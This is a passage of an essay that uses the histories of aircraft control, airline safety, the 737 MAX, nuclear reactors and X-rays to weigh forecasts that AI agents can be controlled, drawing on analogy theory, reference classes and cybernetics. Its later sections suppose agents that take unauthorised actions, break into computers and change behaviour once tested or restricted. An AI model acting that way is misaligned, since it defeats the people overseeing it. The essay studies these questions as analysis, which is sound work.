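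On 25 May 1972 a converted F-8 fighter, piloted by Gary Krier, became the first aircraft to fly entirely dependent on an electronic control system. Wires replaced the whole mechanical linkage between the stick and the control surfaces, and a computer left over from the Apollo programme relayed the pilot's commands (NASA fact sheet). Tomayko's *Computers Take Flight* credits the project with credible evidence that such a system could tolerate real faults and keep working just as well.

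Designers then used the new control to build aircraft that nobody could have flown before. NASA's *F-8 DFBW in flight* lists the F-117A, the X-29 and the X-31 among aircraft that designers made unstable to make them more manoeuvrable. A human pilot could not fly them if the computers failed or received incorrect data. Like the Wrights, these designers replaced natural stability with active control, but the Wrights relied on a pilot who could see the horizon for himself rather than on computers that needed correct data.

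### How safe flying became

The figures largely support what LeCun said about airliners. According to MIT News' *Study*, Arnold Barnett of MIT and his co-author Jan Reig Torra estimate the risk that a passenger who boards a commercial flight will die in an accident or attack:

| Period | Deaths per passenger boarding, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million |
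| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of 39, or about 7% a year. Barnett suggests that extensive training, the work of regulators and accident investigators, and technology such as collision avoidance systems all contributed, but his study measures the trend without separating their effects.

Barnett's series begins too late to show when airlines first became acceptably safe. If the average flight in 1968–77 was only 500 miles, one death per 350,000 boardings is about 0.006 per million passenger-miles, a tenth of the 1900 railway risk used as the standard for steamboats. Airlines had met that standard before the series began. The figures show people continuing for half a century to make an acceptably safe technology safer, which is rarer than fixing an unsafe one.

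The improvement is also uneven. In 2018–22 the risk in the two safer groups of countries was about 1 in 80 million, while passengers in the remaining countries faced 36.5 times the risk in the top group. All these countries had access to much the same aircraft. As with American and British boilers, knowing how to control a machine did not ensure that everyone did.

Recent figures are harder to interpret because a single crash can change the death rate so much. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, counted 387 deaths in 2025 from accidents on scheduled flights, which carried nearly 5 billion passengers. That is 78 deaths per billion passengers, or about 1 in 13 million, close to Barnett's last figure. The rate was up from 65 per billion the year before, even though fatal accidents fell from ten to four. Flight Safety Foundation notes that the Air India crash at Ahmedabad alone caused 260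 of the deaths, including 19 people on the ground. Without it, the rate would have been about 25 per billion.

The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, measures risk in a way that gives most weight to crashes that kill nearly everyone on board. On that measure, IATA (2026) puts the risk in 2025 at 0.17 per million flights, compared with 0.06 in 2024 and a five-year average of 0.12. The rate for accidents of all kinds also varies from year to year. ICAO (2025) reported 1.87 per million departures in 2023 and 2.56 in 2024, and the figure for 2025 is 2.2. Flying is now so safe that a single crash can decide whether a year looks good or bad, so two or three years of data are too few to show whether the long decline in risk has stopped.

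### The 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa. Together the crashes killed 346 people.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward. When the nose was already high, the engines tended to lift it further. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down if a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The software used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and the software pushed the nose down, then did so again after the pilots pulled it up.

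The feedback loop worked as its designers had specified, but it acted on a false measurement. Unlike aircraft that nobody can fly by hand, the MAX could be flown manually. Pilots could switch off the motor that moved the tail, and the crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had done so and landed safely. But Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals and assumed that crews would recognise the fault within seconds. During development, Boeing had also roughly quadrupled how far the software could move the tail each time it activated.

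The crashes interrupted a long improvement in safety. The MAX had two fatal accidents in well under a million flights, a rate of more than two per million. ICAO's worldwide rate was 0.27 in 2024, the worse of its two most recent years. The first crash, of a Lion Air flight, also did not lead to a fix in time to prevent the second. After it, the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

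After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days. The American grounding lasted 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software to compare both sensors and to act only once each time they showed the nose too high. The aviation system did correct itself, but only after a second aircraft full of people had crashed. It could do so because the fleet was small enough to ground and the world had other aircraft to use.

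Barnett's figure for 2018–22 is better than the figure for the previous period, even though it includes both crashes. A worldwide average can keep improving while a new design is far more dangerous than the one it replaces. The breakdown by country hides the problem further. The deaths are counted in the least safe group of countries, which includes Indonesia and Ethiopia, although an American company designed the software and an American agency certified the aircraft.

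### Why a chain reaction can be steered

A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium nuclei. Each split, or fission, releases two or three neutrons, and some of these split further nuclei. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new fissions that each fission directly causes. At *k* = 1 the power is steady, below 1 the reaction dies away, and above 1 it grows.

Most neutrons appear almost at the instant of fission. Engineers call these prompt neutrons. Suppose that each one lives for 0.0001 seconds before it causes another fission, a reasonable figure for many reactors. There are then 10,000 generations in a second. If *k* is only slightly too high, at 1.001, then power grows in one second by

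1.001^10,000 ≈ 22,000

No operator could respond to that, and no motor could push in a control rod quickly enough.

But some neutrons arrive late. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 come from fragments of the split nucleus that decay some time afterwards, on average about 13 seconds later. These delayed neutrons are few, but they wait so long that they dominate the average time between generations:

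0.9935 × 0.0001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.085 seconds

There are now only about 12 generations in a second, so the same error in *k* makes power grow by about 1% in a second (1.001^12 ≈ 1.012) instead of 22,000-fold. Averaging the times is a simplification. If *k* rises abruptly, power first jumps by nearly a fifth, then climbs by 1% to 2% a second. An operator or a simple machine can keep up with that.

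Delayed neutrons give control rods time to work only while *k* stays below about 1.0065, the threshold that physicists call prompt critical. Above it, the prompt neutrons can sustain a growing reaction on their own. At *k* = 1.0075, they alone multiply by about 1.001 in each generation, which produces the same runaway as in the first calculation.

Nobody designed this margin, which depends on the fraction of neutrons that are delayed, a property of the nucleus. Physicists in Washington discovered delayed neutrons in 1939, more than three years before anyone ran a reactor. For plutonium-239 the fraction is about 0.2%, so a reactor that ran on plutonium alone would have about a third of the margin. If the fraction had been a thousand times smaller, people might still have built bombs, but a steady power reactor would have been extremely difficult to control. Engineers chose many other features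 that help with control, including fuels that absorb more neutrons as they heat up and so slow the reaction, but the process they started with was already slow enough to control.

### The first pile

Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. It was a pile of graphite blocks with uranium set among them. The graphite slowed neutrons, making them more likely to split uranium. The control rods were wooden strips with sheets of cadmium attached, a metal that absorbs neutrons strongly.

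The team had several ways to stop the reaction. One rod would drop in automatically if the neutron count passed a set level. Another hung from a rope, and a physicist stood by with an axe to cut it. Three more men waited above the pile with a cadmium solution to pour over it.

On 2 December 1942 George Weil drew out the last rod a little at a time while Fermi watched the counters. The pile contained a few stray neutrons. While *k* is below 1, the reaction multiplies them to a fixed level proportional to 1/(1 − *k*), so the count settles at 10 times the stray level when *k* is 0.9 and 100 times when it is 0.99. Fermi could calculate from each reading what the next should be, and how far the rod had to move before the reaction would sustain itself. Late in the morning the automatic rod dropped because the team had set its limit too low. They resumed in the afternoon, and the reaction sustained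 itself as Fermi had predicted, at about half a watt.

This is a stronger case of control before power than the Wrights'. Fermi approached the dangerous point from below, with an instrument that measured how close he was and a theory that predicted what would happen. The Wrights found that their theory was wrong and discovered their aircraft's worst faults in flight. Fermi's pile also had a heat output of only about a six-billionth of a large modern reactor's, so it was built without a cooling system. The team had shown that people could control a chain reaction, but people still had to learn how to control a power station.

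### Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 also used graphite to slow its neutrons, but used water to carry away the heat. Water absorbs some neutrons. When it boils, steam bubbles replace part of the water, fewer neutrons are lost, and *k* rises. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient. The extra power boils more water, which raises *k* again. In most Western reactors, water both slows the neutrons and carries away the heat, so boiling reduces the reaction.

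That night the staff were testing whether a turbine could power the pumps as it slowed down after a loss of electricity. The reactor's power fell much too low during the preparations. To raise it again, the operators withdrew nearly all the control rods, leaving the equivalent of about eight in the core when the rules required at least 15. Under those conditions, boiling away all the water would have raised *k* by more than four times the margin that delayed neutrons provide.

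When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core. Each rod had a section of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. The rods needed about 18 seconds to go all the way in, but the reactor blew up within about ten.

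The control system itself was therefore part of the hazard. Tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had revealed the fault to people in the Soviet nuclear industry in 1983, but the designers had not modified the rods. At first the Soviet authorities blamed the operators. In 1992 a group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency put much more of the blame on the design, and on an industry in which people had not passed on what they knew.

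After the accident, engineers changed the surviving reactors of this type. They removed the water from beneath the rods, made the rods drop faster, added fixed absorbers and used richer fuel. These changes cut the void effect from about 4.5 times the delayed-neutron margin to about 0.7 times. Control caught up in the ordinary sense, through design fixes after a disaster. But engineers already had the knowledge they needed three years before the accident, and they lacked an institution willing to act on it.

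### How often reactors fail

Delayed neutrons make a chain reaction easy to steer, but a reactor keeps producing heat after the reaction stops, because the fragments left by fission continue to decay. Nobody can therefore fully stop a reactor on demand, which is a limit on control if control includes being able to stop a machine. Immediately after shutdown, the decay heat is about 6% or 7% of full power, or some 200 megawatts in a large reactor. At Fukushima in March 2011, the control rods stopped the chain reactions when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then flooded the backup generators, cooling failed, and three cores melted. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in which the crew misjudged how much water was in the core, was also a failure of cooling.

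The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). They have had three severe accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one per 6,700 reactor-years or so. Three cores melted at Fukushima, so counting cores instead of accidents gives five, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Including partial melts in early and experimental reactors would raise the rate further. A common safety goal for existing plants is at most one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years, and designers claim much lower rates for new plants.

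Three accidents are too few to show whether the industry meets its goal. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 2,300 reactor-years to one in 32,000. In a world with 440 reactors, that means a severe accident anywhere from about every five years to about every 73 years.

The accident record is also too short to show whether reactors have become safer. Two of the three accidents happened in the first 4,000 or so reactor-years and only one in the 16,000 since, but even if the rate had never changed, at least two of three accidents would fall in the first fifth of the record about 10% of the time. If we count cores instead of accidents, two fall in the first fifth and three afterwards, and most of the apparent improvement disappears. Engineers have good reasons apart from this record to think that newer reactors are safer, such as better instruments and the changes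 made after each accident.

Estimates of the harm differ even more. About 30 people died at Chernobyl within months, most of them from radiation sickness. A group of United Nations agencies and the affected governments projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed, while some independent estimates for the whole of Europe run to tens of thousands. The gap comes mainly from whether researchers assume that tiny doses received by millions of people cause a proportionate number of cancers. Even on the higher estimates, nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal.

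### Machines that are useless until somebody can steer them

An aeroplane that nobody can steer has almost no commercial value, so basic control had to come before the industry could exist. A reactor whose power doubles out of control in a fraction of a second explodes or, at best, is ruined. In both cases the builders had to solve much of the control problem to get anything useful. By contrast, a high-pressure boiler that was likely to burst one day could still drive a mill profitably until then.

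Agents seem closer to boilers in this respect, because people already find them useful despite the slow gains in reliability that Narayanan's team measured. The need for control that drove the Wrights and Fermi is weaker when a half-controlled product sells, so their work gives little reason to expect control of agents to come on its own. It is better evidence that developers could choose to test at a scale where errors are survivable and increase power only as measurements support it.

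The airline record better supports the idea that control can catch up with power, because the risk kept falling long after flying had become a mass business. This improvement depended on millions of similar flights, crashes that investigators could study, and regulators who could ground a fleet. Reactors had fewer failures to learn from, but delayed neutrons gave operators seconds or minutes to respond, where the prompt reaction alone would have given them thousandths of a second. A forecast that the next technology will be controllable cannot assume it will have a similar physical advantage.

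## How far a record of past successes supports a forecast

People made boilers and airliners safe enough for ordinary use, and did the same for reactors, though this is less certain. Even if that history is right, it isn't enough by itself to predict that AI agents will be controlled. The three cases may be a poor sample of dangerous technologies, and even a good sample would support a conclusion about agents only if they resembled the earlier machines in the ways that matter for control.

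### Technologies that people gave up

Anyone looking for past technologies to study will mostly think of those still in use, and people tend to keep a dangerous technology only if they can make it acceptable. Suppose inventors produce 20 dangerous technologies and people learn to control ten. They keep nine of those ten and one uncontrolled technology that is too profitable to give up. A historian who studies the ten still in use will find that people controlled 90% of them, although people controlled only 50% of the original 20.

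Hydrogen passenger airships are missing from the usual list of successes. The German airship *Graf Zeppelin* flew more than a million miles from 1928 onwards without killing a passenger, so an observer in 1936 judging by that ship might have called hydrogen airships a success. In May 1937 the *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing in New Jersey, and 36 people died. Passenger service by hydrogen airship ended within days. Helium would have been safer because it does not burn, but the United States had nearly all of it and would not sell it to Germany. Within a few years aeroplanes were carrying passengers across the Atlantic.

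The nuclear-powered aircraft is a less clear case. The American programme began in 1946. AOPA's *The airplane that never was* explains that the idea was attractive because an aircraft that never needed to refuel might stay up for weeks. According to the Air Force Materiel Command, the Air Force aimed to make a first flight in 1956 with a converted B-36 bomber, but the Secretary of Defense abruptly cancelled that part of the work in 1953. President Kennedy ended the rest in 1961, after about $1 billion had been spent. Time's *Grounded by the Budget* reports his estimate that a first experimental flight would cost at least another billion.

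Kennedy said he cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft because a militarily useful one was still a remote prospect. The National Interest's *The Dream of Nuclear Powered Aircraft Was More Like a Flying Chernobyl* adds that people also worried about accidents and doubted that manned bombers had a future. The aircraft should stay in the sample even though it never flew, but it shouldn't be counted as a plain failure of control, because nobody can say how much the danger contributed to its cancellation.

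The number of failures in the record depends on how broadly we define a technology. The nuclear-powered aircraft is a failure, or at least an abandonment, unless we treat it as one use of the nuclear reactor, which was a success. Airships can likewise be counted as part of aviation. Somebody who defines technologies broadly enough will find hardly any that people gave up.

Giving up a dangerous machine prevents the harm, so optimists could count it as a way of controlling the machine. But they would then be forecasting that people will either control AI agents or stop using them, which is a weaker claim than the one LeCun and Hanson make. Giving up was also fairly easy in both cases, because airliners could do the airship's job and missiles could do much of the bomber's.

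The historical record cannot include a technology that killed everybody, because nobody would be left to write it. The absence of such cases is therefore poor evidence that they are unlikely.

### X-rays and late-appearing harm

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895. Doll (1995), in *Hazards of ionising radiation*, reports that within three months an experimenter had given himself a bald patch by trying to detect a coin through his head. Within a year many workers had burnt hands, which some blamed on electric charges and others on ozone or particles of platinum from the tube. Experiments on rats settled the cause only in 1900. By then, skin cancers had begun to appear on hands that the rays had damaged.

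Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues (2015), in *Early X-ray workers*, estimated how dangerous early X-ray work was. They used a book of honour with biographies of 404 people who died from it. To calculate the risk, they also needed the number of people who used X-rays, which nobody had recorded. They therefore checked what share of the victims then at work appeared on the membership lists of X-ray societies, and assumed that the lists included the same share of all users. They estimated that somebody who started in 1896 had a 10% to 25% chance of eventually dying from radiation. For those who started between 1900 and 1908 the chance was 1% to 2%, and by 1935 it was close to zero. The figures for 1896 are the least certain, and Kemerink and colleagues call them somewhat speculative.

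This is a case of control catching up, and it adds to the optimists' record. But people at the time could not have measured it. Among X-ray workers who died of skin cancer, the average time from starting work to death was 30 years. A German study of 1911 had put it at nine and a half years, because X-ray work was then only 15 years old and the study could include only people who had died quickly. Anyone who judges a young technology by its early failures has the same problem, since the slow harms have not yet appeared.

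The remedies also arrived unevenly. In Britain the Röntgen Society recommended a code of practice in 1915, but few people seem to have paid attention to it. In *Dangers Incurred by the X-Ray Operator* (Eller, 1920), a dentist says the sellers of his machine assured him "over and over again" that he did not need a lead screen. About a year after he bought it, his fingers broke out in a rash. An international congress adopted protection rules in 1928, and according to Doll, experts then believed that they had made the work safe. In 1944, nearly 50 years after the discovery of X-rays, a comparison of death notices found that leukaemia accounted for 4.57% of radiologists' deaths, about ten times the 0.44% among other doctors.

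### A date and a standard

X-ray work took about 39 years to become safe if the standard is almost no deaths among new workers, or four to seven years if the standard is a 2% risk of death. Someone who predicted in 1900 that the work would "eventually" be safe was right, but that prediction would not have helped Eller decide whether to buy a lead screen.

No event can count against the claim that control eventually catches up unless the claim includes a date. If agents are still breaking into other companies' computers in 2040, a defender of the claim can say that steam boilers took a century to control. If the claim doesn't set a standard of reliability, a defender can also declare success at any time by choosing a standard that agents already meet.

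A testable version of the forecast might be that by the end of 2031, companies will have run coding agents for a full year with fewer than one unauthorised action per million tasks, and operators will be able to stop any agent within a minute. Those numbers are arbitrary, and an optimist might prefer others. But events could prove this version wrong, and someone deciding how much to spend on control research in 2026 could use it.

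Attaching a condition to the claim can make it just as hard to test. The Brookings Institution's *History's message about regulating AI* concludes from printing, railways and the telegraph that "we can be in control if we will assert ourselves to be in control". If control fails, a defender can always say that people did not assert themselves enough. The essay makes a more useful point about timing, which is that society and regulators had time to catch up with the spindle of the first Industrial Revolution because it took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe. It adds that AI's faster growth may not give them that time.

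### When an analogy supports a conclusion

An argument from analogy starts with a source and a target that share certain features. The source has a further feature, and we infer that the target has it too. Here the source is earlier technologies, the target is AI agents, and the further feature is being brought under control.

Nobody has found an acceptable general rule for separating good arguments by analogy from bad ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). Counting similarities does not work. For example, microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Antarctica is more like the cold Mars of today than the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, which was probably warmer. But the argument is stronger for the ancient Mars, because cold makes life harder.

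The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three requirements in 1966:

- The source and the target must share some observable properties.
- In the source, the shared properties must be causally connected to the further feature.
- The target must not lack any property or cause that was essential in the source.

The causal requirement excludes many comparisons between AI and earlier machines. Boilers were dangerous when they were new, as agents are now, but the danger did not make boilers controllable. A relevant similarity would have to be something that helped engineers and inspectors control them.

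Hesse's requirements are too strict as general rules. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties shared by lightning and the laboratory's "electrical fluid", including colour, a crooked path and the power to melt metals. He suggested that lightning would also be attracted to metal points, as the fluid was. He knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties with the thirteenth, but the suggestion was still worth testing. It is also hard to say which properties are essential without knowing what somebody wants to prove.

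Paul Bartha's 2010 account deals with the second difficulty. He asks the arguer to state exactly how the shared features lead to the further feature in the source, and then to check whether the same connection could hold in the target. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter, so someone might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. Boxes differ from rectangles in many ways, but for Bartha the only differences that matter are those that would stop the proof about rectangles from working for boxes, which he calls critical disanalogies.

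To apply the test to boilers, we have to explain how people made them safer. Boilers burst from a few causes, which were the same from one boiler to the next. Investigators could find those causes by experiment, because a test boiler in a quarry burst for the same reasons as a steamboat boiler on the Ohio. A thicker plate or a better pump kept working after engineers fitted it. Enough people also survived each explosion to learn from it. If any one of these conditions doesn't hold for AI agents, the analogy is seriously weakened, however many other similarities there are.

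Bartha's test also helps to sort the differences that critics list. *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives ten differences between superintelligent AI and nuclear weapons. One is that physicists understand nuclear weapons well enough to calculate roughly how powerful one will be before they build it. That is a critical difference if control depended on such calculations, as it did for Fermi's reactor. Another is that people broadly agree that nuclear weapons kill, while AI researchers disagree about AI's dangers. This difference bears on regulation, which mattered a great deal for boilers, but not on whether engineers can find a method of control.

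In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also concede a possible advantage for AI. Nobody can choose the physics of a reactor, but people who fully understood what they were doing could make many choices about how an AI thinks. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody is anywhere near that understanding. Their list of differences is about systems smarter than humanity, so several do not apply to the agents companies use now.

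An analogy can be useful without supporting a forecast. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She finds that many of them use the comparison to describe strategic problems, to warn against policies that failed, or to get ambitious proposals considered. None of these uses requires AI to be much like a bomb, and finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. The history of boilers is likewise a good reason to try inspection and insurance for AI agents, even if it isn't a reason to expect them to succeed.

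### Bismuth and wax

John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any general test can establish how far past successes support a forecast. *A Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2003) compares two inferences. The first is that some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 degrees Celsius, so all samples do. The second is that some samples of wax melt at 91 degrees Celsius, so all samples do. The two have the same form, but chemists rely on the first and would be foolish to rely on the second.

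Norton argues that a fact about chemistry supports the first inference and no such fact supports the second. Generally, all samples of an element are alike in the property that determines their melting point, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. In his view, every induction gets its strength from such facts about its own subject, so a scientist who wants to know how risky an induction is should investigate those facts.

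"Technology" looks more like "wax" than like "bismuth", because it covers boilers, vaccines, printing presses and language models, and no physical law makes them alike. If some fact connects them, it is probably a fact about people. Hanson suggests one in *An Outside View of AI Control*. The people who start or join an organisation are usually the ones who suffer when it gets out of control, so they have a reason to prevent this. Their efforts to do so have long been a large part of innovation in organisations.

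Past successes would be good grounds for a forecast about AI agents if the people who run a machine generally suffered when it failed, because their reason to make it safe would not depend on what the machine is made of. But this was often not the case with steamboat boilers. Owners and captains gained from running their engines hard, while passengers and bystanders suffered many of the injuries. Kemerink and colleagues' figures for X-rays are somewhat more encouraging, since the people who used X-rays were themselves the victims and the risk fell roughly tenfold within a decade. A company whose agent damages another company's computers is closer to the steamboat owner than to the X-ray worker, unless the law makes it pay for the damage.

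The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Norton's theory gives little guidance when the fact connecting past cases to a new one is uncertain. That fact is uncertain for AI, since people disagree about whether any one fact covers both boilers and agents. The theory still helps identify the question to investigate, which is whether such a fact exists. Another example of a successfully controlled machine would not settle it.

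### Choosing the reference class

Forecasters face a version of this problem when they use a reference class, which is a set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. Using a reference class is often called taking the outside view, while the inside view works from the details of the new case.

Forecasting from a past record can work very well. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. They told researchers that they usually finished such work one day before it was due. They would have forecast better by ignoring their plans and looking at their record.

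Every case belongs to many classes, and Hájek points out in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that an event's probability can change with the class we put it in. He argues that this problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, though philosophers often treat it as a defect of theories that define probability as a frequency.

People arguing about AI have compared it with very different past cases. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, complained to Hanson that people tend to decide what the result ought to be and then pick an analogy. He later called this "reference class tennis" in a blog post, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. One commentator had classed the arrival of self-improving AI with beliefs in a coming new world, which he said had never come true. Hanson had classed it with the arrival of farming and industry, as another jump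 in the rate of economic growth. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, it would be the origin of life and the origin of human design, and he would conclude that the future would be far stranger than people expect.

He trusts an outside view only when the new case differs from the past cases no more than they differ from one another, as when someone draws another ball from a barrel after many earlier draws. A student's next essay, compared with the student's earlier ones, meets this condition. Three machines as different as a boiler, an aeroplane and a reactor are hardly like repeated draws from one barrel, and an AI agent may differ from all of them more than they differ from each other.

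Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the argument by appealing to a reference class. He sees the inside and outside views as the ends of a scale, and he asks how reliable each side's concepts have been. This is a fair challenge to Yudkowsky, because "intelligence" and "self-improvement" also need a record of successful predictions before anybody relies on them.

In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggests using more than one reference class and comparing the results. If the results are similar, the forecast is probably about right, and if they differ, the forecaster needs to think more. They differ for AI agents, because engines, aircraft and reactors give three successes out of three, while adding hydrogen airships and nuclear-powered aircraft as failures gives three out of five.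 Hanson uses both physical devices and social organisations as reference classes, and he expects most future software to be more like the devices because its tasks will be so narrow. Somebody who expects agents to manage companies would put more weight on the organisations.

### The forecast as arithmetic

A simple formula makes it easier to see where people disagree. Let *q* be the chance that AI agents belong with the earlier technologies, meaning that they share the features that let people control those machines. Let *p* be the chance of control if they do belong, and *r* the chance if they do not. The two possibilities exclude each other and cover every case, so the overall chance of control is

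P = q·p + (1 − q)·r

All three inputs must refer to the same date and the same standard of control.

Laplace's rule of succession is one traditional way to estimate *p*. If a forecaster thinks every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely before seeing any cases, then after *s* successes in *n* cases, the chance of success in the next case is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Three successes out of three give (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 0.8. The estimate is less than 1 because three successes are also quite likely if the true rate is somewhat lower.

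For *r*, take 0.3 as an example. An actual estimate would have to come from things that adapt to their controllers, such as animals, organisations, microbes and computer intruders. If *q* is 0.5, the forecast is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

If *q* is 0.1, it is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35

Two people can therefore agree about the whole history of engines, aircraft and reactors and still disagree about whether control of AI is more likely than not. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The table keeps *p* at 0.8 and varies the other two:

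| | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| q = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| q = 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.62 |

Optimists can reach a high forecast by arguing either that agents are much like earlier machines (the top row) or that agents are different but people also manage to control things unlike those machines (the bottom right). Hanson can use either argument, because he thinks people control firms and governments tolerably well. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to the bottom left for superintelligent AI, because they think it is unlike earlier technologies and that humanity would get only one attempt.

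The value of 0.8 for *p* is itself generous, because Laplace's rule treats the three successes as a fair sample and they are not. If the two abandoned technologies count as failures, the rule gives 4/7, or about 0.57. Adding X-rays as a success raises this to 5/8. Requiring control within 20 years lowers it again, because boilers and X-rays then both count as failures by the stricter standards used for them here. Even if aircraft and reactors both pass, only two of the six cases are successes, and the rule gives 3/8.

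These corrections matter much less if *q* is low, because a change in *p* moves the forecast by only *q* times as much, while a change in *r* moves it by (1 − *q*) times as much. With *q* at 0.1 and *r* at 0.3, lowering *p* from 0.8 to 3/8 lowers the forecast from 0.35 to about 0.31. Even certainty that people can control ordinary machines, which would make *p* equal to 1, would raise the forecast only to 0.37. The dispute is therefore mainly about *q* and *r*. Further study of engines, aircraft and reactors can help estimate *q* only by showing which of their features made control possible.

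## What separates a passive machine from an adaptive agent

Inspecting an iron boiler plate does not change its strength. The Franklin Institute team's quarry findings therefore stayed true after engineers acted on them, which helped make boilers controllable. An AI agent may behave differently after people test, correct or restrict it. The more it does so, the lower the estimate should be for *q*, the chance that agents belong with the earlier machines.

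### Passive, adaptive and strategic systems

Control engineers describe a system by its state, *x*, which lists the quantities that matter, such as speed or temperature. They write *u* for the controller's input and x′ for the rate at which the state changes. Systems then fall into three grades:

- Passive: x′ = f(x, u). The law *f* stays the same however people use the system, so a controller can learn it once and rely on it. Maxwell's equation for an engine with a governor is a law of this kind.
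- Adaptive: x′ = f(x, u, θ), where θ is a set of numbers that change with experience according to a second law, θ′ = g(x, u, θ). The same input in the same state can have a different effect next month.
- Strategic: x′ = f(x, u, θ, π), where π is the controller's policy, meaning the rule by which it chooses inputs. Staff who work harder because they know that the manager checks on Fridays are responding to the rule as well as to the checks.

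The line between passive and adaptive depends partly on what the controller knows. A controller who knows *g* and can measure θ can treat θ as part of the state of a larger passive system. Adaptation makes control harder when the controller cannot measure θ or does not know how θ changes.

Feedback can still control a machine that adapts to some extent. Suppose a machine's output is *a* times its input, and the controller has estimated *a* as 2. The target output is 10, so the controller starts with an input of 5, and after each step it changes the input by half the remaining error. Each correction multiplies the error by 1 − *a*/2. If experience raises *a* to 3, that factor is −0.5, so the output swings above and below 10 but settles there. If *a* rises to 5, the factor is −1.5, and every correction makes the error larger. The corrections shrink the error whenever *a* is between 0 and 4,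 even if the controller has not detected the change, and enlarge it when *a* is above 4.

### Requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), worked out how many different responses a controller needs. His reasoning can be shown with a dial that has six positions, numbered 0 to 5, with 0 following 5. The dial should stay at 0, but a disturbance moves it forward by 0 to 5 places. An operator sees where it has gone and can then move it forward by 0, 1 or 2 places. This is enough to get it to 0 from 4, 5 or 0, but from 1, 2 or 3 the most consistent result the operator can achieve is to bring it to 3 each time.

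Six disturbances and three responses therefore leave two outcomes. With six responses, the operator could always restore the dial to 0. In general, if different disturbances have different results under the same response, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety.

The law allows a controller to be simpler than the thing it controls. A thermostat has only two responses, on and off, but it can keep a room comfortable because almost all the complexity of the air's molecules averages out before it affects the temperature. An agent's complexity is less likely to average out, because an agent that meets an obstacle may look for another way to its goal, and each new way is a disturbance that its controller has to counter.

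Chin and colleagues also include in variety how often a controller can intervene and whether its decisions use all the power it has. Someone who can stop an agent at any time but reads only one command in a hundred has less variety than the power to stop it would otherwise give them. A controller can also reduce the number of disturbances. If a peg kept the dial from reaching 1, 2 or 3, three responses would be enough. Cutting an agent's network connection reduces disturbances in the same way.

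*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a related argument that a controller acting only on errors cannot be perfect. If it were, the error would always be zero, and the controller would have no information about the disturbances it had to counter. Watt's governor had this limitation, which is why a lightly loaded engine ran slightly fast. Likewise, people who control an agent only by reacting to its mistakes cannot eliminate them all, because they rely on those mistakes to know what to correct.

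### Whether a controller must model what it controls

The title of Roger Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper claims that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If this were true in the ordinary sense of "model", nobody could control a language model without understanding it in some detail.

They proved something narrower. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the theorem for regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible. The simplest of these must be a homomorphic image of the system, which means that each state of the system corresponds to one state of the regulator, although several system states may share the same regulator state. For an operator with six responses, the "model" is just a table that gives one move for each position of the dial.

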